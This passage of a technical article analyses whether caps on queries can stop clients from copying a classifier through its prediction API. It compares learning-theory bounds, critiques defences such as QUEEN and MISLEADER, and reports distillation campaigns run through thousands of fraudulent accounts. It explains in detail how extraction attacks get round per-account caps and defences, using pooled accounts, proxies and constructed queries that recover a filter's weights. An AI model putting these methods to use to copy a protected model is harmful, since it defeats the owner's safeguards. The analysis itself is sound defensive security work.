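A result of this kind shows how the number of examples grows with d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), but not what that number is. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy do state a constant in their theorem, which limits the error of the vote to 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n. For the spam filter, it gives a guarantee only with at least about 69 billion examples. It improves on the 1989 formula only if ε is smaller than about 2^(−1,250,000). The theorem therefore gives no usable sample size, but the constant comes from the method of proof, and three voting classifiers presumably do far better in practice.

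The table lists each bound for d = 64 and ε = δ = 0.01, and the cost of that many answers at $0.0001 each.

| Result | Random examples | Price |
|---|---|---|
| **Every learner needs at least** | | |
| Rare emails, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | 197 | 2 cents |
| Two filters, Blumer and colleagues | 456 | 5 cents |
| Rare emails, Devroye and Lugosi | 525 | 5 cents |
| Rare emails, exact calculation | 1,038 | 10 cents |
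| **Enough for some learner** | | |
| Counting filters with 32-bit weights | 142,000 | $14 |
| Double sample, solved directly | 180,000 | $18 |
| Double sample, formula of Blumer and colleagues | 530,000 | $53 |
| Vote of three, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | 69 billion | $6.9 million |

The classical lower and upper bounds, 197 and 530,000 examples, differ by a factor of about 2,700. Theorists would say they nearly agree, since they differ only by constants and a logarithmic factor, but together they are almost useless for choosing a number because every plausible limit on queries lies between them. More careful arithmetic narrows the gap to a factor of about 140.

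The gap narrows much further if we require only a small expected error, averaged over samples, rather than a small error with 99% confidence. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues mention a version of the lower bound for this case, (d − 1)/(2eε), which comes to 1,159 examples. For the upper bound, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth give a learner whose expected error is at most d/(n + 1) after n examples, so 6,399 examples are enough for an expected error of 1%.

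Their method treats the new email and the n labelled ones as a single set of n + 1 inputs. It lists every labelling of this set that the class can produce and joins two labellings by a line if they differ on exactly one input. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that there are few enough lines to give each one a direction so that at most d lead away from any labelling. If the known labels leave both answers possible for the new email, exactly two labellings fit them, and a line joins the two. The learner predicts the answer given by the labelling that the line points to, so it is wrong only if the line leads away from the true labelling. Therefore, at most d of the n + 1 inputs would cause a mistake if their label were the missing one. In a random sample, each input is equally likely to be the unlabelled one, so the chance of a mistake is at most d/(n + 1).

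This learner has two drawbacks for a real client. With 6,400 emails, the list of labellings has around 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could carry out the method as described. Its low average error may also hide occasional large errors. Using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, a 99% guarantee requires about 640,000 examples. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2023 that for some classes a version of the method does have such rare, large errors, contrary to earlier hopes that a better analysis would remove the need for the extra examples.

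### When no member of the class fits

All these numbers assume the realizable case. In the agnostic case, where ε is the copy's excess error over the best member of the class, the sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². For the spam filter's d, ε and δ, this gives 686,000 instead of 6,860, ignoring constant factors.

The ε is squared because the client has to compare imperfect filters. In the realizable case, one disagreement with the target is enough to discard a candidate. If every candidate makes mistakes, the client has to estimate which makes fewer. Telling apart error rates of 25% and 26% is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses for a bias of ε. The comparison is easier when mistakes are rare, because the counts vary less.

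Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the rate changes between the two cases. Let L* be the error of the best classifier in the class. They constructed a learner whose sample complexity is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε),

and older lower bounds show that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.01, the second factor is 200 if the best linear filter disagrees with the target on 1% of emails, and 2,600 if it disagrees on 25%. A client with nearly the right class therefore pays little for its mistake, while one with a badly wrong class needs thirteen times as many examples and still ends up with a poor copy.

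The standard agnostic model also allows the same input to have different labels on different occasions, whereas a prediction server normally gives the same input the same label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when the labels are deterministic, meaning that a fixed function outside the class supplies them. How much this reduces the number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If K is finite, the number of examples grows only like 1/ε. For fixed d and δ, it is at most of order K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better. The previous upper bound was of order K/ε.

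The learner picks the member of the class that best fits the sample, but uses the true label for any input it has already seen. Memorising labels helps only if the inputs on which members of the class disagree are few enough to come up again. Two linear filters can disagree on infinitely many emails, so K is infinite for the spam filter's class, and the 1/ε² rate remains. A fixed but complicated target can label new emails as unpredictably as a coin toss, and knowing that a repeated email would get the same label doesn't help a client that never sees the same email twice.

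### Sufficient for the client, necessary for the owner

A client planning to copy the filter can use the upper bound to find a sufficient number of examples. If the target is linear, 530,000 random examples give the client at least a 99% chance of a copy with an error of at most 1%, whatever the target's weights and whatever mail arrives. The client can budget $53 for these examples.

The owner, by contrast, needs a number of examples with which every client fails. The 530,000 figure can't be used for this, because the theorem leaves open what happens with fewer examples. A client may succeed with a small fraction of that number, either because the mail is easier to learn from than the worst case or because the proof overestimates how many examples are needed. Only a lower bound can give the owner any assurance, and that assurance is limited. With fewer than 1,038 examples, each learner fails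 too often for some filter in the class and some distribution of mail. In that distribution, 92% of all emails have identical features, so the company's mail almost certainly does not follow it.

The proof sets the total probability of the rare emails at 8ε, so it uses a different distribution for each value of ε. If we fix the distribution for ε = 1%, learning gets easier as the client draws more examples, because it sees more of the rare emails. A client that just remembers their labels and guesses the labels of the others has an average error of 0.007% after 5,000 examples.

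The honest mail provider's 10,000 answers a day fall between the two kinds of bound if the standard is 99% confidence, but not if it is expected error. The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth would turn one day's random examples into a copy with an expected error of at most 64/10,001, or 0.64%, for every linear filter and every distribution of mail. The provider could not run that method in practice, but the labels it bought for a dollar would contain enough information for the copy.

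## From sample bounds to a cap on queries

The company could still try to keep its filter secret by selling each client fewer answers than a copy requires. Suppose it considers a copy harmful if the copy's error is 1% or less, and it limits each client to 500 answers. The lower bound supports this cap only under several assumptions.

### Five premises

1. The client's queries are independent draws from one distribution of mail, the same one that defines the error.
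2. Each answer is a label and nothing else.
3. The client starts out knowing only the hypothesis class, and the mail and the filter are those of the lower bound. One common email makes up 92% of the mail, 63 rare emails share the other 8% equally, and the filter's labels for the rare ones are as unpredictable as coin tosses.
4. The cap counts every query whose answer reaches the client.
5. A copy does harm only if its error is at most 1%.

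If all five premises hold, the client will almost certainly do no harm. It has at most 500 answers (premise 4), all for random emails (premise 1). A sample of 500 misses any given rare email with probability (1 − 0.08/63)⁵⁰⁰, or 53%, so about 33 of the 63 are missing from it. The answers for other emails don't help predict the missing labels, and the client has no other information (premises 2 and 3), so it must guess, and on average it gets about 17 wrong. Each mistake adds 0.127% to the error, so a copy with an error of at most 1% can contain no more than seven. Only a copy that accurate can be harmful (premise 5), and the chance of so few mistakes is less than one in 400.

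The argument depends on every premise. A client that chose its queries could send the 63 rare emails. If the server returned the filter's sum along with the label, 64 suitable answers would determine all the weights. A client that knew which words usually indicate spam could do better than random guessing. A spammer may need only one spam email that passes. If a premise fails, the filter may still be safe, but the bound is no longer a reason to think so.

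### Why 500 and not 1,037

We saw earlier that a client needs at least 1,038 random examples to have a 99% chance of an error of 1% or less. This doesn't show that a cap of 1,037 is safe. It shows only that, with 1,037 examples, for every client there is some filter on which it misses that error target more than 1% of the time. The client could still meet the target 98% of the time on that filter.

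PAC learning defines success from the client's point of view. The client wants a small probability of failure, so a method counts as unsuccessful if it fails slightly too often. The owner wants the client to have a small probability of success, which is a much stronger requirement. In the example above, a client with 1,037 answers instead of 500 makes 8.4 mistakes on average but has about a 38% chance of making seven or fewer, which few owners would call protection. An owner who relies on a lower bound should therefore calculate how likely a client is to succeed under the proposed cap. In this example, the cap has to be just under 600 to reduce that probability to 1%.

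### The error that a cap leaves

We can also fix the cap and ask how good a copy it allows. If we set d = 64 and the number of examples to 100 in the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, (d − 1)/(32ε), we get ε = 1.97%. So if the company sells only 100 answers, the theorem guarantees only that, for each client, some filter and distribution of mail will leave the client with an error of about 2% or more at least one time in a hundred. A copy that agrees with the filter on 98% of emails would be good enough for many rivals.

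The exact calculation for the rare emails gives a better floor. If their total probability is p instead of 8%, the client's average error after m examples is at least

(p/2)·(1 − p/63)ᵐ.

If p is small, the missing emails hardly matter, and if p is large, the client soon sees them all. For m ≥ 62 examples, the worst value for the client is p = 63/(m + 1), which gives a floor close to (d − 1)/(2em), or 11.6/m. With 100 examples, the floor is 11.5%.

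The table compares both floors with Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's upper bound of 64/(m + 1). The last column shows how long the mail provider that wants 10,000 answers a day would take to reach the cap.

| Cap | Floor from the theorem | Floor on average error | Upper bound on average error | Lasts the mail provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.5% | 50% (by guessing) | 14 minutes |
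| 1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 2.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 0.12% | 0.64% | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 0.0020% | 0.012% | 0.064% | 10 days |

Both floors are inversely proportional to the cap, so allowing ten times as many answers reduces each floor to a tenth. A real client's error would fall faster, because each row assumes the worst distribution for its cap, while the company's mail does not change with the cap. With the distribution for 100 answers, where the rare emails make up 62% of all mail, the average error of a client that remembers labels falls from 11.5% after 100 answers to 4.3% after 200 and 0.0015% after 1,000.

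### What honest clients need

A cap of 500 would suit a newsletter editor who checks a few drafts a week. The mail provider would reach it in 72 minutes, having paid five cents. A cap of 10,000 would last the provider a day, but by then the bound leaves an average error of only 0.12%. To rely on that cap, the company would have to believe that a copy is harmless if it disagrees with the filter on one email in 500.

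A richer hypothesis class would raise the floor, but it wouldn't make the company's own classifier any harder to copy. To keep the average error at 1% or more after 10,000 answers, the VC dimension would have to be about 545, and after a year at 10,000 answers a day, about 200,000. Large neural networks may well reach the second figure, so the formula seems to permit a generous cap for them. But the floor is guaranteed only for some network in the class, one whose labels for thousands of rare inputs are unrelated to each other and to everything else the client has seen. A company that trained a network on real mail would have no reason to think its network is like this. The owner of a large network therefore depends even more on premise 3.

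### One client with many accounts

Premise 4 is an assumption about customers, and no theorem can establish it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues build it into their extraction experiment by giving a single client a budget of q queries and no other source of answers. A real company usually counts queries per account, but a client can open several accounts or share answers with other clients, and a random example is equally useful whichever account requested it. With k accounts, a client therefore gets k times the cap, and the lower bound on its error falls by the same factor. In the example with 63 rare emails, four accounts with 500 answers each raise the chance of a harmful copy from less than 0.25% to more than 99%.

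A quota that renews has the same effect over time. If the company allows 500 answers a day, a single account can collect 2,000 in four days. The company could replace the filter each time the quota renews, but old answers lose value only to the extent that the old and new filters disagree. If they disagree on 2% of emails, a copy that disagrees with the old filter on 1% disagrees with the new one on at most 3%.

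Resale is a further difficulty because a reseller that passes its customers' mail to the filter sees every label that comes back. Its customers are thus paying for it to collect random labeled examples from real mail. The cap puts the reseller out of business if the company treats it as one client, but a separate quota for each of its customers gives the reseller many times the cap.

Companies that sell access to large language models have reported pooling on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to train their own models on the output of Anthropic's model Claude, a practice called distillation. The laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If they had spread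 the exchanges evenly, a cap of 700 per account would not have blocked any exchanges.

Much of this access came through commercial proxy services that resell it. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, which helped Anthropic connect them. A company that counted queries only by account would have missed these links. OpenAI reported similar conduct in the same month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

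NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint US warning issued in September, describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The companies also spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, so that no single one sees the whole campaign. The agencies advise providers to compare their records with one another. A cap therefore has to count queries across every channel through which a client can reach the model.

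These models generate text, while the VC bound concerns classifiers that return one of two labels. The campaigns therefore don't test the bound, but they show that clients with enough to gain will open thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defenses have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%. For a classifier, a cut of that size would raise the floor on a copy's error by a factor of 10 to 100. Whether that would be enough depends on how many answers the client was getting before. A client with a million answers would still have between 10,000 and 100,000.

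If the company capped the total number of answers it gave to all clients, Premise 4 would hold however many accounts anyone opened. However, with a cap of 500 answers, the company would earn only five cents in total.

### Limits derived from the wrong kind of bound

Some researchers have used learning theory to design or justify defences against model extraction. It is easy here to confuse a sufficient number of examples with a necessary one, partly because the usual wording doesn't clearly distinguish the two. For instance, Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples "are needed" to learn a linear classifier, but the classical result is that this many are sufficient.

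*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence with an explicit limit that depends on this distinction. The system protects an image classifier that returns a probability for every class. It maps each query to a point in a plane, where the owner's training images of each class form a cluster. The area around each cluster's centre is called sensitive, because images from there are the most useful for training a copy. Each unaltered answer to a sensitive query covers a small disc around the query's point. Once the discs cover a set fraction of the sensitive region, the system answers further queries there with false probabilities, designed to make a copy trained on them worse.

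To decide how many honest answers to allow, Chen and colleagues offer a theorem. If the client is to have no more than a probability δ of reaching an error of ε, the limit is

(1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 26,500 answers. The proof is one application of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. If we pick a classifier and then test it on 26,500 random inputs, the error rate we observe is within one percentage point of the true rate with probability at least 99%.

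That sample size is sufficient for measuring the error of one classifier, but it is not a valid limit on what a client can learn. With a smaller sample, the inequality gives a weaker guarantee, but the measurement may still be accurate. The inequality also doesn't apply directly to a copy, because the proof requires a classifier chosen before the sample is seen, and the client chooses the copy afterwards. The classical bounds include the VC dimension to allow for that choice, but the formula in *QUEEN* does not. It therefore gives the same limit for a class of infinite VC dimension as for a class of two classifiers that always disagree, where one answer identifies the target.

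The spam filter shows how wrong the limit can be. With 26,500 random examples, the learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an average error of at most 0.24%. By Markov's inequality, its error exceeds 1% at most 24% of the time. Under the theorem in *QUEEN*, the client would have at most a 1% chance of getting a copy with an error of 1% or less, but the actual chance is at least 75%. If the VC dimension were above about 1,440, the floor on the average error after 26,500 answers would be more than 1%. The limit would then look more reasonable, but only by coincidence, because its formula does not depend on the dimension.

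The system's count is also incomplete. If a query lies close to an earlier one, the system returns the classifier's unaltered output without adding to the count. Chen and colleagues suggest that the owner can detect multiple accounts by their internet addresses, and add that a widely distributed attack would cost the client more.

None of this shows that the defence fails in practice, because its effect in experiments comes from the falsified probabilities, not from the theorem. Chen and colleagues chose the disc size and the threshold to keep the protected classifier accurate. In a test with ten classes of images and 50,000 queries, a client that trained directly on the returned probabilities got a copy with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 87% without the defence. However, a client that ignored the probabilities and kept only the most likely class from each answer still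 reached 81%, compared with 84% without the defence.

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different tool from learning theory, Rademacher complexity, and does not derive a cap on queries from it. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best-fitting function in a class can match random signs on a sample of n inputs. A class that can match any signs has high complexity, and a small class matches them poorly once n is large. The paper's defence replaces the target with three networks of different designs and averages their predictions. Each network learns to agree with the target on ordinary data while hindering a simulated client that tries to copy it.

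The main theorem concerns a quantity that combines the defender's loss with that of the copy. It bounds the difference between the value of this quantity on n samples and its value over the whole distribution, assuming that the client's queries come from the same distribution as ordinary data. The difference is at most

2B·Rₙ + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where B is the largest possible loss and Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity. Cheng and colleagues present this as part of a formal guarantee for the defence. But it is an upper bound on a difference. When n is large, it shows that results on the sample carry over to new data, which is good news for a client as well as for the defender. When n is small, the bound is large, and a large upper bound is compatible with a small difference. For the spam filter's class, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a limit of √(2d·ln(en/d)/n)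 on the complexity. With 100 examples this is 1.36, although the complexity can never exceed 1, so the theorem would exclude nothing at all. Anyone who read a cap off it would repeat the mistake in *QUEEN*.

A second theorem in *MISLEADER*, which covers clients that have no real data and use invented images as queries, has the same limitation. It states that a copy can do worse on real images than on invented ones by at most a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. Cheng and colleagues infer that increasing this distance makes copying harder, but the theorem shows only that a larger gap in performance becomes possible.

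As with *QUEEN*, the experiments have to be judged on their own. Clients had large query budgets, including 20 million queries to a ten-class image classifier when the server returned probabilities and 8 million when it returned only labels. The defence reduced the accuracy of one type of copy from 87% to 41% with probabilities, and from 85% to 71% with labels alone. These results may be useful to an owner who wants to make copies less accurate, but they don't identify a number of queries below which copying is impossible.

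### Charging for what a query reveals

An owner can make clients do more computation for revealing queries instead of refusing queries beyond a limit. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) require the client to solve a computational puzzle before it can read an answer. The client must find a string that, when added to a text from the server and hashed, gives a result starting with k zero bits. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution in one step.

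The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the client's queries have revealed. To estimate this, the owner splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote on every query. An answer reveals little about any one part of the data if nearly all the models agree, and more if they disagree. The server adds up these estimates for each account and compares the total with that of a typical honest user who has sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

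In a test with handwritten digits, the puzzles increased the time for 10,000 ordinary queries from 74 seconds to 84. The same number of queries with unrelated photographs took almost six hours. A client that wants a valuable model can probably spare a computer for six hours, but attacks that use invented images are delayed more. One such attack on an image classifier required 20 million queries, and the puzzles extended it from less than four days to 34.

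A client can weaken the scheme by using several accounts, because the time needed to solve a puzzle rises exponentially with each account's own total. Suppose a client's queries would raise the puzzle time to 1,000 seconds if they all came from one account. If the client divides them evenly among ten accounts, each account's puzzle takes only about two seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues propose setting the difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it, so that dividing the queries would not reduce the total solving time. They left implementing and testing this idea to future work.

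The scheme has little effect on a client with real data. In the same experiments, one client sent 8,000 ordinary images to a classifier that was 95.6% accurate, and also trained its copy on 8,000 unlabelled images. The copy was 91.7% accurate, and the puzzles lengthened the querying from 132 seconds to 163. Better estimates of what each query reveals would not change this. If premise 1 holds, the client draws its queries from the same distribution as honest customers, so puzzles whose difficulty depends on the content of a query are on average equally hard for both. Such puzzles can single out only clients that send unusual queries, and the lower bound for random examples does not apply to those clients.

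## When the client chooses its queries

A client that constructs its own inputs to a linear filter needs a number of answers that grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε. The client's average error in the worst case is at least 1.2% with 1,000 random examples, but the client can guarantee an error of about 0.012% by constructing the same number of queries, if the mail points in all directions equally often.

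### A line through the centre of a circle

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues compare learning with copying using a filter that has only two features. Multiplying both of an email's features by the same positive number doesn't change its label, so we can treat each email as a point on a circle and the filter as a line through the centre, with spam on one side. If all points on the circle are equally likely, locating the line to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but a client that chooses its queries needs only on the order of log(1/ε).

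They argue that a learner given random examples must see points close to the line on both sides. A random point falls that close with probability proportional to ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε random examples.

In this simple case we can also calculate the exact average error. Opposite points have opposite labels, so we can move all m examples onto the same half of the circle without losing information. The label changes at one place on this half, the boundary. If we join the two ends of the half, the m examples and the boundary divide it into m + 1 pieces, whose average length is 1/(m + 1) of the half. The labels show only which two neighbouring examples the boundary lies between. The gap between those examples consists of two pieces, so its average length is 2/(m + 1). The best guess is the middle of the gap, which misses the boundary by a quarter of the gap on average. The average error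 is therefore 1/(2(m + 1)), and no learner can do better on average over all lines. An average error of 1% takes 49 examples, and 0.01% takes 4,999.

A client that chooses its queries can use binary search. It asks for the label at 0°. The label at 180° is the opposite, so the boundary must lie between them. The client then queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. The table shows a run with the hidden boundary at 77°.

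| Query | Angle | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | spam | 0° and 180° |
| 2 | 90° | legitimate | 0° and 90° |
| 3 | 45° | spam | 45° and 90° |
| 4 | 67.5° | spam | 67.5° and 90° |
| 5 | 78.75° | legitimate | 67.5° and 78.75° |
| 6 | 73.13° | spam | 73.13° and 78.75° |
| 7 | 75.94° | spam | 75.94° and 78.75° |

The client guesses 77.34°, the midpoint of the last range, and its copy disagrees with the filter on 0.19% of emails. After q queries the error is at most 2⁻ᵠ wherever the boundary is, so seven queries guarantee an error below 1% and 14 guarantee one below 0.01%. Reducing the error by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, takes seven more queries, while a client with random examples needs another 4,950 examples.

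### From two features to 64

With 64 features, each possible filter is a point on the unit sphere in 64 dimensions. A query x divides this sphere with a flat cut through its centre. Filters on one side of the cut classify x as spam and those on the other classify it as legitimate, so the answer rules out one side. The version space is the set of filters that fit all the answers so far.

A random email becomes less useful as the version space shrinks. If all the remaining filters agree on the email, its cut misses the version space, and the client learns nothing from the answer. A client that constructs its queries can make each cut pass through the middle. Halving the version space's width in each of its 63 dimensions means halving its volume 63 times, so the number of queries grows like n·log(1/ε) for n features. Even with a tiny volume, the version space can be long and thin, and two filters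 at its ends may disagree often, so a good method also has to cut across the longest direction.

In 2017, Lin Chen, Hamed Hassani and Amin Karbasi proposed breaking the problem into low-dimensional pieces. In a simple version, the client starts with inputs where only the first two features can be nonzero. On these inputs, the filter's boundary is a line through the centre of a circle, and a binary search finds the direction of (w₁, w₂), written as a unit vector v. The client then repeats the search in the plane containing v and the third feature's axis to find the direction of (w₁, w₂, w₃). Continuing one feature at a time, it estimates all 64 weights, up to a common scale, after 63 binary searches.

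The errors of the separate searches add up slowly. Suppose each search finds its direction to within an angle η. Each new plane multiplies the cosine of the total error by at least cos η, so the total angle after 63 searches is at most about √63·η, or about eight times the error of one search. With nine halvings in each plane and one initial query, the client sends 568 queries and η is π/1024. The total angle is then at most 0.0244 radians, and the copy disagrees with the filter on at most 0.78% of emails if all directions are equally likely. The method works for every filter in the class, with no chance of failure. The queries cost less than six cents, and a client with the mail provider's quota of 10,000 answers a day would finish in 82 minutes.

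### A copy for nine cents

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an attack designed by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and others. In each round, the attack approximates the whole version space, then constructs a query that shrinks the approximation quickly. The researchers trained linear classifiers on several public datasets and answered the attack's queries with only the correct labels. For the largest classifier, a digit classifier with 64 features, the attack took 900 queries, which cost nine cents, to reduce the distance between the two weight vectors to 0.0001. The attack always finished in under two minutes.

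They ended each run when the copy came within the chosen distance of the true weights. A real attacker can't measure that distance, but they also tried stopping once the copy had changed little over several rounds, with similar results. Checking the finished copy against random emails would take many more queries. If the copy disagrees with the filter on one in 31,000 emails, an attacker would need about 145,000 test emails for a 99% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

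To reach an average error equal to that rate of disagreement, 0.0032%, a learner needs at least 364,000 random examples under the worst distribution of mail. The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth needs at most about two million under any distribution. The smaller number is 400 times the number of queries the attack used. The comparison is not exact, because the conversion to 0.0032% assumes that all directions are equally likely and the figure of 364,000 does not. But *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) cites results by Philip Long showing that the number of random examples needed is also of order n/ε when all directions are equally likely.

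For other distributions, a small distance between the weight vectors does not guarantee a small error, because most of the mail might lie close to the boundary. To handle this, a client can first collect real emails without sending them to the filter. If it collects on the order of (n/ε)·log(1/ε) emails, any linear filter that labels all of them correctly is very likely to have an error of at most ε. The client then constructs queries that determine the label of every email in the collection. Older methods do this with roughly n²·log(1/ε) queries. *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020), by Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan, reduces the number to nearly n·log(1/ε) for any distribution. Without the unlabelled emails, the client can't know where real mail falls, and all of it might be where the client's copy is wrong.

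### What N labels can distinguish

A client that can choose any query still gets only one of two labels each time, which limits how fast it can learn. Suppose the client follows a fixed strategy, so its first query is always the same and each later query depends only on the earlier answers. The possible courses of the attack then form a tree that branches in two at each query, with at most 2ᴺ endpoints after N queries. Two targets that lead to the same endpoint give the same answers, so the client returns the same copy for both. N label-only answers can therefore distinguish at most 2ᴺ classifiers. If the client also makes random choices, we can apply the argument to each possible outcome of those choices and average.

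In the spam filter's 64 dimensions, the possible filters within a small angle θ of a given copy take up about θ⁶³/20 of the sphere. For θ = 0.0001 this share is about 2⁻⁸⁴¹, so covering the whole sphere takes at least 842 queries. The attack used 900, which is within 7% of the fewest queries with which any method could guarantee a copy this close. If all filters are equally likely, a client with 831 queries succeeds less than one time in a thousand.

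For an error of 1%, the same calculation gives a minimum of 319 queries for a client that returns a linear filter. 63 binary searches reach that error with 568 queries, so the number required is between 319 and 568. The next table compares the two kinds of client. The column for random examples uses the worst distribution for each cap, and the other two columns assume that all directions are equally likely.

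| Cap | Random examples: floor on average error | Chosen queries: floor on error | Chosen queries: error that binary searches guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5% | 11% | under 50% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 0.14% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.0006% | 0.012% |

With chosen queries, the owner can double the floor by lowering the cap by 63 answers, instead of having to halve the cap. In this setting, a cap below about 300 protects against a 1% copy because it makes the client's chance of success tiny, not merely less than 99%. But the calculation treats every filter as equally likely, and a client that knows something about spam would consider some filters more likely than others.

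The counting argument also explains why random examples are inefficient. As we saw, the labels of 10,000 emails chosen in advance carry at most about an eighteenth of a bit each, while a client that adapts its queries to the answers can get almost a full bit from each one. The one-bit limit applies only to ordinary queries. Krivcenko and colleagues prove that on the order of log(n/ε) queries would suffice for a quantum computer that could submit many inputs in superposition, but a conventional prediction server accepts one definite input at a time.

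### The floor that remains

For classes in general, choosing queries removes the factor 1/ε from the lower bound but not the VC dimension. A client that can construct the rare emails doesn't have to wait for them, but it still can't predict their labels.

Suppose the mail consists of 64 equally likely emails, e₁, …, e₆₄, and the owner labels each one by tossing a coin. One wrong label is an error of 1.6%, so a copy with an error of at most 1% must get all 64 right. There are 2⁶⁴ possible results of the tosses and N answers can distinguish only 2ᴺ of them, so the client needs 64 queries. With 63, its chance of success is at most one half. This argument doesn't need the earlier assumption that the client queries only inputs in the shattered set, because an answer to any query rules out at most half of the possibilities on average.

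Tolerating more errors lowers the floor but does not remove it. If the client may get eight of the 64 labels wrong, an error of 12.5%, each copy is good enough for about 5.1 billion of the 2⁶⁴ labellings, and the client still needs at least 32 queries. For a shattered set of d equally likely inputs and any ε below 1/2, the minimum is at least (1 − H(ε))·d, where

H(ε) = −ε·log₂ ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε).

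At a fixed ε, this is a constant fraction of d, so the floor falls from order d/ε to order d.

Some classes need hardly more queries than this lower bound. A client can learn a parity on n bits by querying the n inputs that contain a single 1. Learning from random examples takes only a few more than n, so choosing the inputs saves few queries. It does save a great deal of computing time if the labels are noisy.

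*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of the same order for a client that receives random positive examples as well as making queries, as in Valiant's original model, and whose copy must have no false positives. In the spam example, this client could read the filter's spam folder. Simple counting doesn't cover this case, because the emails in the folder depend on the hidden weights and can reveal more than one bit each. The paper shows that the client still needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples and queries in total to reach an error of 1/3 with a failure probability of 1/3. For d = 64 that is only seven, so the bound is useful for showing how the requirement grows with d, but not for setting a cap.

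### Looking for a narrow interval

Binary search needs to start from two inputs with different labels, and in some classes these are hard to find. Suppose a bank flags payments between two secret amounts, and one payment in 1,000 falls in this interval. A copy that flags nothing has an error of 0.1%. To do better, the client has to find an amount that the bank flags.

If all payments are sorted by amount into 1,000 groups of equal size, and the secret interval could be any one of these groups, a negative answer rules out only one of them. After k queries, the client has found the interval with probability at most k/1,000. Constructing inputs doesn't help, because the client could already query every possible amount. In general, finding an interval that contains a fraction ε of the inputs takes about 1/ε queries, as many as with random examples.

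Once the client has a flagged amount, one binary search below it finds the lower limit and another above it finds the upper one. With 17 queries for each search, the copy misclassifies at most eight payments in a million, less than 1% of those the bank flags. A client that starts with a flagged payment, perhaps its own, therefore needs 34 queries. Otherwise, it may first need 1,000 queries to find one.

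Linear filters with a constant term can cause the same difficulty if they rarely give one of the labels. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study such filters for normally distributed inputs. If the rarer label has probability p, their algorithm needs about min(1/p, 1/ε) queries to find examples of it, followed by about n times a power of log(1/ε) further queries. The client can skip the search if it already has a few random examples of the rare label, for instance from an existing dataset.

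A client can also avoid the search by sending very large inputs. When all the features are a million times their usual size, the constant hardly affects the sum, so an input and its negative will almost always get different labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this trick is fragile, since a tiny amount of noise can make answers far from the normal range useless. An owner can also refuse such inputs. For inputs spread evenly over a ball, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett showed earlier that a client restricted to the ball needs nearly 1/p queries to find the first rare example.

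The 1/ε bound for intervals applies only to narrow targets. If the bank flagged a fifth of all payments, five well-spaced queries would find a flagged one. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, draws a related distinction between finding a good copy and knowing that it is good. If the bank flags nothing, a client that guesses this is right from the start but can confirm it only by ruling out every interval of the relevant size. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan showed that choosing queries is again an advantage if the client doesn't have to verify its copy. For any class of finite VC dimension, any fixed distribution and any learner that uses random examples, there is a learner that chooses its queries and eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. How soon this happens depends on the target, so neither the bank nor the client can use the result to predict how many queries a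 copy will take.

### Choosing among real inputs

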